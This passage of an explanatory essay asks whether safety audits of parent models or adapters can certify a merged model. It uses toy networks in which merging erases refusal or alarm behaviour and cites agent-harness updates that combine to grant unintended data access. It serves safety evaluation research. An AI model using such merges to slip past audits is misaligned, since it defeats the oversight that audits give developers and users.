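# Can audits of component models certify a merged or adapter-stacked model?

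## What a component audit says and what a merge changes

Model merging makes a new language model by doing arithmetic on the weights of existing ones, without further training. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how a model responds to a given text. Developers usually train one large general model, the base model, and then fine-tune copies of it by training them further on narrower material, such as mathematics problems or examples of refusing dangerous requests. Merging combines several of these copies into a single model that takes no more compute to run than any one of them. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) reports that merging went from niche to mainstream in about two years, helped by public toolkits that require little expertise.

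Suppose two developers fine-tune the same base model, one for medical questions and the other for writing code. An auditor gives each fine-tuned model 3,000 harmful requests, and each refuses all of them. A third developer then averages the two models' weights and publishes the untested result. The two originals are the parent models, the result is the merged model, and a component audit is an assessment of one part before anyone combines it with others. Can the two component audits and the averaging formula support any assured claim about the merged model? The same question arises when someone loads two small add-on modules, called adapters, onto one base model at once.

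### How the recipes compute a weight

Common merging methods require component models with identical architectures and, in practice, models trained from the same base. Two networks that start from different random weights end up with their internal units in unrelated orders, so averaging their weights combines units that do different jobs.

Weight averaging takes the plain mean of the parents' weights. Task arithmetic, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, works with differences instead. Subtracting the base model's weights from a parent's weights gives that parent's task vector; the developer multiplies each task vector by a chosen number, its merge weight, and adds the results to the base:

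$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda_1\tau_1 + \lambda_2\tau_2$$

TIES (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023, *TIES-Merging*) is designed to keep task vectors from cancelling each other. It keeps only the largest entries of each vector (the top 20% by default), finds whether the total movement for each weight is greater up or down, and averages only the updates in that direction. DARE (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023, *Language Models are Super Mario*) deletes a random share *p* of each task vector and multiplies the rest by 1/(1−*p*), which leaves the expected update unchanged. Another method then merges the results. SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) moves from one parent model to the other along an arc, because the straight-line average of two vectors that point in different directions is too short. It merges two models at a time, usually layer by layer.

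A single weight can show how far these recipes diverge. If the weight is 1.0 in the base model, 1.2 in the first parent and 0.7 in the second, its entries in the two task vectors are +0.2 and −0.3.

| Recipe | Calculation | Merged weight |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | (1.2 + 0.7) / 2 | 0.95 |
| Task arithmetic, both merge weights 1 | 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Task arithmetic, both merge weights 0.5 | 1.0 + 0.1 − 0.15 | 0.95 |
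| TIES, if both updates survive the trimming | down wins, 0.3 against 0.2; 1.0 − 0.3 | 0.7 |
| DARE with *p* = 0.5, then task arithmetic with merge weights 1 | each update doubles or vanishes at random | 1.0, 1.4, 0.4 or 0.8 |

SLERP is left out because its angle depends on the whole vector. The steps here are far larger than in real fine-tuning, which Yu and colleagues found typically changes a weight by less than 0.002, but the pattern holds at any size. TIES happens to reproduce the second parent's value at this weight and may reproduce the first parent's at the next. DARE's four possible outcomes average 0.9, the task-arithmetic value, but a developer draws only once and publishes the result, so a full description of the recipe has to include the random seed.

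People merge models because it often works. Across eight image-classification tasks, Ilharco and colleagues found that adding two task vectors preserved on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialised models, and adding all eight preserved 91.2%. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments. The base model produced toxic text in 4.8% of samples, and the fine-tuned model, which is the base plus the full task vector, did so in 57%. Subtracting a scaled version of the vector from the base reduced the rate to 0.8%. The same task vector could therefore raise or lower toxicity depending on its coefficient, but an audit of the fine-tuned model would have measured only the 57% rate.

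### Adapters and stacking

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is the usual form of adapter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze a weight matrix *W* of the base model and train two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product has the same shape as *W*. The layer then computes

$$h = Wx + BAx$$

with a constant scaling factor on the second term. If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* is *d* by *r* and *A* is *r* by *k*, and the rank *r* can be tiny. For the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, a rank of 4 shrank the file that a developer has to store per task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A developer can add *BA* into *W* permanently, or subtract it later and put a different adapter in its place.

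Hu and colleagues had one adapter at a time in mind. Using several together has since become a research area of its own, which Mao, Ge and colleagues (2024) review in *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models*. Stacking two adapters on one base gives

$$W + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$$

which is task arithmetic with merge weights of 1, since each product *BA* is a task vector for its matrix. Inside that one matrix the two corrections simply add. The next layer, however, receives an input that both corrections have altered, and it passes that input through nonlinear functions. From there on the second adapter operates on signals that never occurred during its own audit, and the change in the final answer is no longer the sum of the two separate changes. Testing every stack in advance soon becomes impractical, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of adapters.

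### What an audit samples

An audit can be a simple file check. The checks in *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) compare an adapter's size and declared base version with what the merge needs, which catches broken or mismatched files. In a safety audit of a language model, the auditor collects prompts, runs the model on them and scores the answers to get a failure rate for one fixed set of weights. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds that this rate also depends on the scoring rule, the sampling protocol, the threat model and the method of provoking failures. Changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

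Most published safety claims rest on tests with few or no failures. If a model fails on a fraction *p* of prompts, its chance of passing *n* independent prompts is (1−*p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. So if a model passes *n* prompts without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. For the 3,000 refusals in the opening case, this bound is 0.1%. Kaur applies the exact version to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, where a run without failures bounds the rate at 0.57%, or one in 174. A model that fails on one in a thousand prompts has a 59% chance of passing all 520. Bounding the rate at one in ten thousand takes about 30,000 prompts without a failure.

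These figures assume that the prompts are independent, but benchmark prompts often come in families of variations on a template. With families of ten and a mild correlation within each (0.1), Kaur's approximate correction treats 520 prompts as about 270 independent ones, which nearly doubles the bound. The prompts must also resemble the ones that users will send, because a clean result on test prompts does not bound the failure rate on other prompts unless some further assumption connects the two populations. Kaur measured a clear gap between two popular benchmarks and ordinary chatbot traffic. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures in about 5.5% of runs on fixed prompts even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove chance from a model's choice of words. An audit that takes one answer per prompt can therefore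 miss failures that a second run would expose.

Some published 0% results do not fit the formula. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares several developers' reports and finds one result from repeated runs of a single task, another that counts tasks with 30 attempts each, and a third in which the attempts per task vary from 5 to 30. None of these counts can be used as *n*, and a 0% reported without a count gives no bound.

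For the merged model in the opening case, *n* is zero. The formula therefore gives (1−*p*)⁰ = 1 for every *p*, so the data are compatible with any failure rate. The parents' 6,000 refusals are evidence about the merged model only if we add a premise connecting its behaviour to theirs.

### Certificates and transfer

A certificate states a claim about a model, the conditions on that claim, and its strength. The three grades of strength are a proof for all inputs in a set, a statistical bound of the kind just described, and a documented expert judgement.

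For a proof, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) offers an example small enough to follow by hand. The network takes a number *x* between 0 and 1 and outputs

$$y = \max(0,\,2x-1) - \max(0,\,\tfrac12-x)$$

On the lower half of the input range, up to ½, the output is *x* − ½, which never exceeds 0. On the upper half it is 2*x* − 1, which never exceeds 1. This proves, without sampling, that the output is at most 1 for all of the infinitely many inputs. But the proof applies only to these weights. If the 2 were changed to a 3, the output would reach 2 at *x* = 1.

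Expert judgement covers arguments that weigh mixed evidence and put the reasoning on record. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) makes such an argument about merging instruction-tuned models back toward their public base models. It calls the base a "safety floor" because anyone can already download it, and argues that a merge between the two is therefore at least as safe as the base alone. The paper also tests merges from 10% to 90% on two model families. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed almost flat, while scores on a toxicity test declined toward the base model's level. These runs tested the merged models themselves. The floor argument extends beyond the runs and supports a claim about added risk to the world, since misusers gain little that they lacked before. It does not give a failure rate for a merged model that a company deploys to customers.

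Transfer means drawing a conclusion about a combined model without testing it, based on its parts' certificates and the full combining recipe, including the method, the merge weights and any random seed. It can also use further tests of the parts and calculations on the model weights, such as how far apart the parts' weights are. The conclusion may be weaker than the certificates. For example, two proofs might yield only a statistical bound, or two bounds of 0.1% might yield one of 2%. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) falls outside this definition because its release scheme evaluates the interpolated model itself and can fall back on the old one.

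### Never, or within stated bounds

On one view, component audits can never assure the safety of the combined system. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two AI agents, neither of which can reach a forbidden goal alone, may reach it together when the goal requires a capability from each. Spera concludes that combining separately checked components gives no formal guarantee of safety, however carefully the components were designed. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar result for agents treated as computer programs. Both papers are about agents that act together, and neither deals with averaged weights. Applied to merging, this view implies that component audits can help a developer discard bad components, but assurance of the merged model must begin with an audit of that model.

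The other view is that audit results can transfer to a merged model within stated bounds. In *Model Merging via Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2025) start from a case where transfer works, such as a service that sends each request to one of the two parents at random. Its expected error is exactly the weighted average of the parents' errors on those requests, so bounds on the parents carry over without new tests. Dalili and Mahdavi then derive a bound that depends on how well each parent does on its own task, how sensitive its loss (the error measure used in training) is to small changes in the weights, and how much worse it does on the other parents' tasks. To measure the last of these, an auditor would have to test the medical model on code and the code model on medicine. To get from the random choice between parents to one merged set of weights, they assume that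 near the base model the network's output changes linearly with the weights.

*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) looks for conditions under which task arithmetic provably succeeds. Some researchers instead base their arguments on the path between two models in weight space, citing a low loss barrier (little rise in error along the path) or a safety basin (a region where measured safety stays high). For systems with learned components in general, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls for evidence about each component to include assumptions and guarantees, expressed in terms that matter to neighbouring components. It treats moving from that evidence to a claim about the whole system as an unsolved problem. The two camps disagree mainly about whether anyone can find premises that are checkable before the merge and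 also true of real models.

Rahamim and colleagues propose that mergeability, roughly how well a model keeps its accuracy through a merge, belongs to the individual model, so a developer could certify it once for all future partners. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Demystifying Mergeability*. They merged image classifiers for 20 tasks in all 190 pairs by five methods and tried to predict the resulting accuracy from 28 measurements on each pair. Their predictions correlated with the outcomes at between 0.45 and 0.70, which accounts for about a fifth to a half of the variation. The measurements that mattered differed from method to method, and some had opposite effects under different methods. The experiment measured accuracy, not safety, but if safety behaves the same way, a component certificate would have to name the partners and the merging method for which it holds.

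## Examples and proofs in which sound parts make an unsound whole

Safe parts do not always make a safe whole, so component audits cannot replace testing the merged model. One counterexample is enough to prove this, and counterexamples are easy to build. Three are small enough to check by hand. Each is unsafe for a different reason, so a repair for one does not help with the others.

### Two networks that cancel

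Take a network with one input *x*, two hidden units and one output. The hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass a positive number through and turn a negative one into 0. In network A the hidden weights are 1 and −1 and both output weights are 1, so the network computes

$$\max(0,\,x) + \max(0,\,-x) = |x|$$

Network B has hidden weights −1 and 1 and the same output weights as network A. It adds the same two terms in the other order, so it also computes |*x*|. Averaging the weights of A and B gives hidden weights of 0 and 0, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input. If the output controls an alarm that should sound whenever |*x*| is greater than 1, both parents trigger it correctly for every input, but the merged network never triggers it.

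No audit of behaviour could have predicted this, however thorough. A and B give the same answer on every input, so an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs must write the same report on both. Yet averaging A with a copy of itself gives |*x*|, and averaging A with B gives 0. Since the reports and the recipe are the same in both cases, the auditor has to look at the weights to predict which merged model will result.

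Swapping B's two hidden units turns it into A without changing what it computes, which suggests reordering units before averaging. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) looks for the reordering of one network's units that best matches the other network, then averages the two. Matching helps only partly in real language models. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) trained two small GPT-2-style models from scratch and measured the loss barrier, which is the largest amount by which the loss on the straight line between two models exceeds the average of the two models' own losses. Plain averaging gave a barrier of 4.35, and matching the weights first reduced it to 1.57. If the loss is in the usual natural-log units, the typical probability of the correct next token falls by a factor of about 77 without matching and about 5 with it. Reordering can fail even in tiny networks. *Git Re-Basin*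 also gives an example of two networks, each with two hidden layers of two units, that both classify a simple pattern perfectly but cannot be joined by a low-loss straight line under any reordering.

Developers who merge fine-tuned models have a good answer to this example. Song and Zheng explain that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights keep their hidden units in the same roles, so the ordering problem does not arise. To turn A into B, fine-tuning would have to reverse the sign of both hidden weights. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that averages of separately pretrained language models scored close to chance on benchmarks. In continued pretraining, where the runs share a starting point, averages did slightly better than running all the models and combining their outputs.

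A shared base does not guarantee that fine-tuned models end up in the same basin (a region of low loss). *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) describes pretrained models as generally settling in one basin during fine-tuning, but it also cites evidence that random variation in training can send language models into different basins. A shared base is not always necessary, either. In very wide networks, according to *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025), the barrier between independently trained models almost disappears without reordering their neurons, if the outputs are recalibrated. A certificate that relies on a shared base therefore needs evidence about the particular parent models, not just the name of their base.

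### Two updates that add up

When the models share a base, the main difficulty is that updates made for different tasks can disturb one another, which *Model Merging* (2026) calls task interference. In a simple example, a model's score must not exceed 1 on any input. The base model scores 0 on a certain input, and each of two updates adds 0.6, so both fine-tuned models stay within the limit on that input. If the score depends linearly on the weights, a model with both updates scores 1.2 and exceeds the limit.

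Two models that each refuse a harmful request can combine into one that complies. Suppose the base model's score for refusing the request exceeds its score for complying by 1, and each of two fine-tuning runs reduces this margin by 0.6. Each fine-tuned model still refuses, by a margin of 0.4. If the effects of the two updates add, applying both reduces the margin to −0.2, and the combined model complies.

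The outcome here depends on how the models are merged. With merge weights of 0.5, the updates would add only 0.6 in total, since the average of models that are linear in their weights never scores higher than the worse parent. Adding whole models instead of updates also changes the result. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) studies conditions under which adding two models' weights adds their logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. Under those conditions, the two margins of 0.4 add up to 0.8 and the merged model refuses, because adding whole models counts the base model's margin of 1 twice, while task arithmetic counts it once. Because the logits add, a claim that refusal ranks above every alternative transfers to the summed model if it holds for both parents. A claim that some logit stays below a fixed limit does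 not transfer, since two logits of 0.6 add up to 1.2.

Auditors can solve this problem by reporting the measured value as well as the pass. Two passes show only that the total is at most 2, but two reported values of 0.6 let the developer predict a total of 1.2. A developer who expects ten updates could also set a budget in advance and allow each update to add at most 0.1. Both methods assume that the effects add.

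### Two changes that do nothing alone

Effects stop adding as soon as a network has two layers. Let

$$f(x) = v \cdot w \cdot x$$

with *v* = *w* = 0, so that the output is 0 for every input. Changing *w* to 1 leaves the output at 0, because *v* is still 0. Changing *v* to 1 instead also leaves it at 0. Making both changes gives *f*(*x*) = *x*. Averaging the two changed networks gives *v* = *w* = ½ and an output of *x*/4, so the average of two networks that do nothing does something. An auditor who recorded exact effects, which was enough in the previous example, would have written down 0 twice.

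Writing Δ for a change and multiplying out shows where the extra output comes from:

$$(v+\Delta v)(w+\Delta w)\,x = vwx + v\,\Delta w\,x + \Delta v\,w\,x + \Delta v\,\Delta w\,x$$

The two middle terms are the effects that separate audits measure. The last one, the cross term, exists only when both changes are present.

The example also works with nonzero starting weights. Suppose *v* = *w* = 0.1, each update raises one of the two weights to 1, and the output at *x* = 1 must not exceed 0.5. The base network outputs 0.01 and each network with one update outputs 0.1, so all three are within the limit. Adding the two measured effects of 0.09 each to the base output predicts 0.19 for both updates together. The true output is 1.00, which exceeds the limit, and the cross term accounts for the missing 0.81.

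Stacked adapters produce the same term. Suppose that one adapter adds *B*₁*A*₁ to a matrix *W*, and another adds *B*₂*A*₂ to the matrix *V* in the next layer. Leaving out the nonlinear function between the layers, the cross term is

$$B_2\,(A_2B_1)\,A_1x$$

The product in brackets is small, with dimensions equal to the adapters' ranks, so anyone with both files can compute it before stacking them. If it is zero, the second adapter does not respond to anything the first adds, and the cross term vanishes. This check would work for two linear layers, but a language model has nonlinear functions between its layers, and adapters usually change many layers at once. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of layers, as well as products of three or more changes.

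When fine-tuning makes only small changes, there is reason to expect small cross terms, because the product of two small numbers is smaller still. But each output of a large matrix sums thousands of these products, so a guarantee requires a bound on the whole sum.

### Spera's theorem

A product is nonzero only if both factors are, so it works like the word "and". The same pattern underlies Spera's theorem about AI agents. Spera treats capabilities as points and adds rules for combining them. Each rule lists a set of required capabilities and the capabilities an agent gains once it has the whole set. The points and rules form a directed hypergraph, in which a rule can start from several points at once, whereas an arrow in an ordinary graph starts from one.

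The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl(*A*), is every capability an agent can reach from that set. The computation starts with the set, applies every rule whose requirements are met, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. In Spera's travel-booking example, the agent begins with two capabilities, understanding a request and looking up the customer's profile. Understanding the request unlocks flight search, hotel search and a visa check. The two searches and the profile together unlock price comparison. After five rounds the agent has all twelve capabilities in the example. The last is a package offer, which requires a booked flight, a booked hotel and insurance.

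Now mark some capabilities as forbidden and call that set *F*. A set *A* is safe if its closure contains none of them:

$$\mathrm{cl}(A) \cap F = \varnothing$$

Spera's counterexample has three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and a forbidden *f*, and one rule, that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together give *f*. For instance, *u*₁ might be reading patients' records, *u*₂ posting to a public website, and *f* publishing the records. An agent with only *u*₁ or only *u*₂ cannot reach *f*, so each agent is safe, but together they can reach it. Joining two safe sets can therefore produce an unsafe one, so safe sets are not closed under union.

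Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new, since the same effect is familiar from logic and computer security. A follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), reduces the theorem to one rule in a database query language: *p*₁ and *p*₂ imply *q*.

The theorem depends on rules that require two or more capabilities together. If every rule starts from a single capability, one of the original sets could already reach anything the combined set can, so joining safe sets is always safe. Agents often fail this single-capability condition. Spera found joint requirements in 42.6% of 900 recorded agent runs from two benchmarks. Most of these requirements may be harmless, so the figure is not a rate of safety failures.

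Spera's framework does not describe merged weights, for two reasons. First, combined agents have the union of their capabilities, whereas averaging weights can destroy an ability that both parents had, as it did with |*x*|. Second, a set in the framework can only become less safe as it grows. A merged model can also become unsafe by losing something, such as its tendency to refuse, and the framework cannot express harm that comes from loss. For weights, the product *v*·*w*·*x* is the evidence that corresponds to the theorem.

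### A hardness claim that fails

Part of this analysis concerns minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe but become safe if any one member is removed. Spera also claims that deciding whether a given set is one of these is coNP-complete. If so, no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Spera's own closure algorithm does this check quickly. The first run checks that the whole set reaches something forbidden. Each further run leaves out one member and checks that the rest does not. Removing members never lets a set reach more, so no other subsets need checking. A set of ten capabilities takes eleven runs, and each run takes time proportional to the size of the rule list. The claim is therefore false unless P = NP, though Spera repeats it in the follow-up.

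The mistake is in the problem the proof builds on. A transversal of a family of sets is a set that shares at least one member with each of them. Recognising a minimal transversal is easy, by the same method of leaving out one member at a time, but Spera assumes it is coNP-complete, citing an early paper by Eiter and Gottlob. In *Hypergraph Transversal Computation and Related Problems in Logic and AI*, Eiter and Gottlob describe the difficulty of a different problem as unknown. That problem is deciding whether a given list contains all the minimal transversals and nothing else.

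Finding the smallest unsafe set, however, is hard. Database designers use the same closure operation to find which columns of a table determine which others. *Targeted Least Cardinality Candidate Key for Relational Databases* (2024) notes that computing a closure takes linear time, but finding the smallest key, a set of columns that determines all the rest, is NP-hard. If we add a rule that all the columns together yield a forbidden item, the search for the smallest key becomes a search for the smallest unsafe set.

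A developer who has a particular combination in mind can still determine whether it is safe without running the agents together. Given the rules and a list of each agent's capabilities, the developer only needs to compute the closure of the combined list once. Component audits therefore transfer fully to the combination, even within the framework that produced the impossibility theorem, provided that they list capabilities instead of reporting a pass and that someone knows the rules.

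### Can better components repair the failure?

Spera draws a strong moral from the theorem, that the failure "cannot be patched by better component design". Within the framework, however, there is a design rule that does patch it. Choose a set *S* of capabilities whose closure contains nothing forbidden, and admit only components whose capabilities all lie in *S*. Any combination of admitted components then lies in *S* as well, and a smaller set never reaches more than a larger one:

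$$A_1,\dots,A_n \subseteq S \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{cl}(A_1\cup\dots\cup A_n) \subseteq \mathrm{cl}(S)$$

The closure of *S* contains nothing forbidden, so the closure of the combination contains nothing forbidden either. The argument holds for any number of components, including ones nobody has built yet, and an auditor can check each component alone.

The drawback is that the auditor must reject components that are harmless by themselves. In the three-capability example, *S* may contain *u*₁ or *u*₂ but not both. If it contains *u*₁, the auditor must reject every component with *u*₂, even one that would never be combined with a component that has *u*₁. In general, *S* must leave out at least one member of every minimal unsafe set, so the banned capabilities form a transversal of those sets.

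Sometimes banning a few tools is enough to rule out every unsafe combination. Suppose that a forbidden goal needs 30 ingredients and that a different pair of tools can supply each one. More than a billion minimal sets of tools (2³⁰) reach the goal, too many to list and test. But banning both tools that supply any one ingredient makes every remaining combination safe.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* gives an example in which no list of approved agents can allow every safe pair and exclude every unsafe one, where a pair is allowed exactly when both agents are on the list. The agents are numbered senders and receivers. Each sender transmits its number and stops, and each receiver runs a dangerous program if it gets its own number and otherwise does nothing. All of them are safe alone, and a sender and a receiver are unsafe together exactly when their numbers match.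 Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so a list that allows every safe pair must include all four. That list also allows sender 1 with receiver 1, which is an unsafe pair.

The proof rules out a list that is exactly right, but a cautious list is still possible. For example, a list with all the senders and none of the receivers guarantees that every approved pair is safe, although it excludes receivers that would be harmless with almost any partner. The paper's summary, that the safety of a system cannot follow from that of its individual agents, holds if an agent's "safety" means only that it is safe alone.

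Spera's remark is defensible on the same reading. Membership in *S* is a stricter test than being safe alone, and someone has to choose *S* by considering the whole system before the component audits begin. Assume-guarantee reasoning in program verification divides the work similarly, since each component's proof relies on stated assumptions about its surroundings. The guarantee also holds only while the rules stay the same. A new tool or a newly discovered way of combining old ones adds a rule, and the closure of *S* may then contain something forbidden.

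### From one exception to a rate

A counterexample shows that certifying a whole as safe because its parts passed requires a further premise, but it doesn't show how often that inference would be wrong. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this for agents in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*. They kept the language model fixed and let the harness, the software around it, update its own memory, prompts, skills and tools. In their introductory example, one update adds Bob to a group that may use the stored bank accounts, and another stores a bank account. Bob gets access to that account only if both updates are present.

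The researchers did not design any update to cause harm. They counted a combination as eligible only if the original system and every smaller combination of the same updates were safe and still useful.

| Benchmark | Updates combined | Eligible combinations | Unsafe only when combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 2 | 157 | 22 (14.0%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 | 11 | 2 (18.2%) |
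| Agent Security Bench | 2 | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) |
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 3 | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent Security Bench | 3 | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

The highest rate rests on only 11 pairs, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. Agent Security Bench has much lower rates partly because it includes a broader mix of pairs, many with little reason to interact. There is no single failure rate for combined updates here, because the rate depends heavily on which combinations one counts. The triples also show that testing every pair is not enough. Similarly, if the product example is extended to three weights at zero, only changing all three has an effect. These rates describe harness updates, so they are weak evidence of how often merged weights fail, although researchers have observed failures in real merges too.

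Despite these counterexamples, each toy network has a guarantee that holds under certain conditions. For the networks that compute |*x*|, if every parent has a first hidden weight of at least ½, a second of at most −½, and output weights of at least 1, then any average of the parents meets the same conditions, so its output is never below ½|*x*|. Network A meets these conditions and network B does not, although they compute the same function. For the score with a limit of 1, allowing each of two updates to add at most 0.5 is enough to stay within the limit. For *v*·*w*·*x*, keeping *v* at 0 holds the output at 0 whatever the value of *w*, but it also rules out changes to *v* that have no effect on their own.

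All three conditions are shared safe sets, but each set is a region of weight space instead of a list of capabilities. In networks this small, a line of algebra proves that every model in the region is safe. For a language model with billions of weights, someone would have to show this for every model the recipe could produce in the region, but audits of the parents test only a few points in it.

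## When proofs about parts do add up: program verification and merged source code

Engineers who verify programs have combined proofs about separate components since the early 1980s. For each component, they write a contract that states a guarantee and the assumptions about the component's surroundings under which it holds. Abadi and Lamport (1994) explain in *Open Systems in TLA* that a guarantee needs assumptions because no system behaves as intended in a sufficiently hostile environment. A component audit of a language model also rests on an assumption, usually unwritten, that nobody will change the model's weights afterwards.

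### Assumptions and guarantees

Under the basic rule, if component M₁ guarantees a property G whenever an assumption A holds, and component M₂ guarantees A, then M₁ and M₂ running together guarantee G.

The two-layer network *v*·*w*·*x* from the previous section shows how this rule can succeed where separate audits failed. For inputs *x* between −1 and 1, the first layer computes *h* = *wx* and the second computes *y* = *vh*, and *y* must stay between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose a different developer maintains each layer, and the two agree on an assumption about the signal between them: *h* stays between −1 and 1. The first developer guarantees this by keeping *w* between −1 and 1. The second has to respect the limit on *y* for every *h* in the agreed range, which means keeping *v* between −0.5 and 0.5. Then

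$$|y| = |v|\cdot|h| \le 0.5 \cdot 1 = 0.5$$

and neither developer needs to know the other's weight.

In the earlier example, raising *v* to 1 passed a component audit because *w* was still 0.1. Under the contract, the auditor must also test *h* = 1. That gives an output of 1, so the auditor rejects the update. The contract blocks this update even if nobody changes *w*, which is the same drawback that the shared safe sets in the previous section have.

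*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves the rule for programs that communicate. The assumption A is a program that must be able to do everything M₂ can do. If M₁ made an error when running with M₂, it could make the same error when running with A, so a proof that M₁ is correct with A also shows that it is correct with M₂. The paper also proves the converse, that a suitable A exists whenever the combined system is correct. But that proof uses M₂ itself as A, and the method saves work only when someone finds an A much simpler than M₂.

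*Proofs of Networks of Processes* (Misra and Chandy, 1981) deals with processes that communicate only through messages, and specifies each process by a pair of assertions. In 1983 Jones addressed programs that share variables, where one program can overwrite another's data mid-calculation. Jones's contracts have a rely condition, which describes the outside changes the program tolerates, and a guarantee condition, which limits the changes the program makes. For instance, a program might rely on other programs never lowering a counter, and guarantee that it never lowers the counter either. According to *Generalised rely-guarantee concurrency* (2016), a program has to meet its guarantee only as long as its environment meets the rely condition.

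According to *Operational methods in semantics* (2025), the purpose of all these rules is to let anyone combine proofs knowing only what each one establishes, not how the program works inside. A developer wants the same from component audits before a merge.

### Assumptions that run in a circle

Components often depend on each other, so each one's guarantee serves as the other's assumption. Abadi and Lamport give a general rule for this case in *Composing Specifications* but warn that its reasoning is circular and not always valid. Under the two-process version in *A Logical View of Composition*, if p₁ guarantees M₁ whenever M₂ holds, and p₂ guarantees M₂ whenever M₁ holds, then both M₁ and M₂ hold.

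The rule can fail. Suppose two programs each hold a number that starts at 0, and each keeps copying the other's number. Both meet the contract "my number will eventually be 1 if yours will", so the rule concludes that both numbers reach 1, but they stay at 0 forever. The rule gives a correct conclusion for the contract "my number is always 0 if yours is". Both numbers start at 0 and copying a 0 gives a 0, so the conclusion can be proved one step at a time. The difference is that "always 0" is what verifiers call a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens, while "eventually 1" requires that something good will happen.

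Safety properties need one more precaution. Suppose two other programs are meant to hold 0, and both jump to 7 at step five. If each contract says only "if yours is always 0, then mine is", both programs have met it, because each one's assumption was false. Lamport's note on *Composing Specifications* describes a similar loophole, in which a system breaks its guarantee first and its environment breaks the assumption only later. Abadi and Lamport, in *Conjoining Specifications*, close it by requiring the guarantee to hold at least one step longer than the assumption. Both assumptions still held at step four, so both programs had to hold 0 at step five, and both broke their contracts. If every component meets a contract of this form, no step can be the first at which something fails.

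Circular contracts mainly add convenience rather than proving power, since *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000) shows how to turn proofs that use them into proofs without circularity. In *Composition*, Lamport came to describe reasoning by components as a way to make proofs harder. This objection is serious for an engineer who could reason about the whole system directly, but weaker for a developer who chooses among hundreds of adapters and cannot examine every combination.

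### A security property that fails on connection

Contracts work for properties that can be checked on a single run of a program. Secrecy can't be checked that way, because it depends on what else could have happened. Noninterference requires that secret inputs have no effect on what an ordinary user sees. For systems that behave partly at random, a common version requires that nothing the user sees rules out any sequence of secret inputs. McCullough's *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988) examined whether such properties survive when systems are connected. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), which McCullough co-wrote, gives a small example in which such a property is lost.

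System A receives secret messages and sends others at random moments. At some point it publicly outputs "stop", followed by "odd" or "even" according to the total number of secret messages it has sent and received. An observer learns nothing about the secret inputs, because A may have sent one extra message, which would have changed the answer. System B works the same way, except that it receives "stop" instead of sending it.

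When the two systems are connected, every secret message one of them sends goes to the other, and A's "stop" goes to B. Both systems count every message that passes between them, but a secret message from outside reaches only one of them. If A outputs "odd" and B outputs "even", the observer knows that at least one secret message came in from outside. The connected system therefore leaks secret information, although neither system did when it ran alone.

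McCullough's remedy is a stronger property called restrictiveness. A secret input must not change any part of the system's state that can affect later public behaviour. System B fails because a secret message just before "stop" changes the word that follows. McCullough (1990) shows in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* that connecting restrictive systems always produces another restrictive system. The proof treats two states as equivalent if they differ only in secret information. If a restrictive system starts in equivalent states and receives equivalent inputs, it ends in equivalent states and produces equivalent outputs. Since the outputs of one system are the inputs of the next, the equivalence holds throughout the network.

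Shi, McDermid and Moffett (1993), in *Applying noninterference to composition of systems*, point out that a property strong enough to survive every connection can demand too much of the components. They instead take the actual connections into account and use rely and guarantee conditions. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) prove that noninterference survives when there is no feedback, meaning that no system's output can return to it. The example has feedback because A and B send messages to each other.

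The choice of property therefore matters as much as the quality of the audit. Perfect audits of A and B would both have confirmed the weaker property, but the connected system would still have leaked.

### Clean merges that go wrong

In the examples so far, the components keep running side by side. The closest counterpart to a weight merge is the three-way merge of source code. Two programmers copy a base program O and edit their copies, which gives the variants A and B. A tool such as Git then applies both sets of edits to O and produces the merged program M. This resembles task arithmetic, with edits in place of task vectors:

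$$M = O + (A - O) + (B - O)$$

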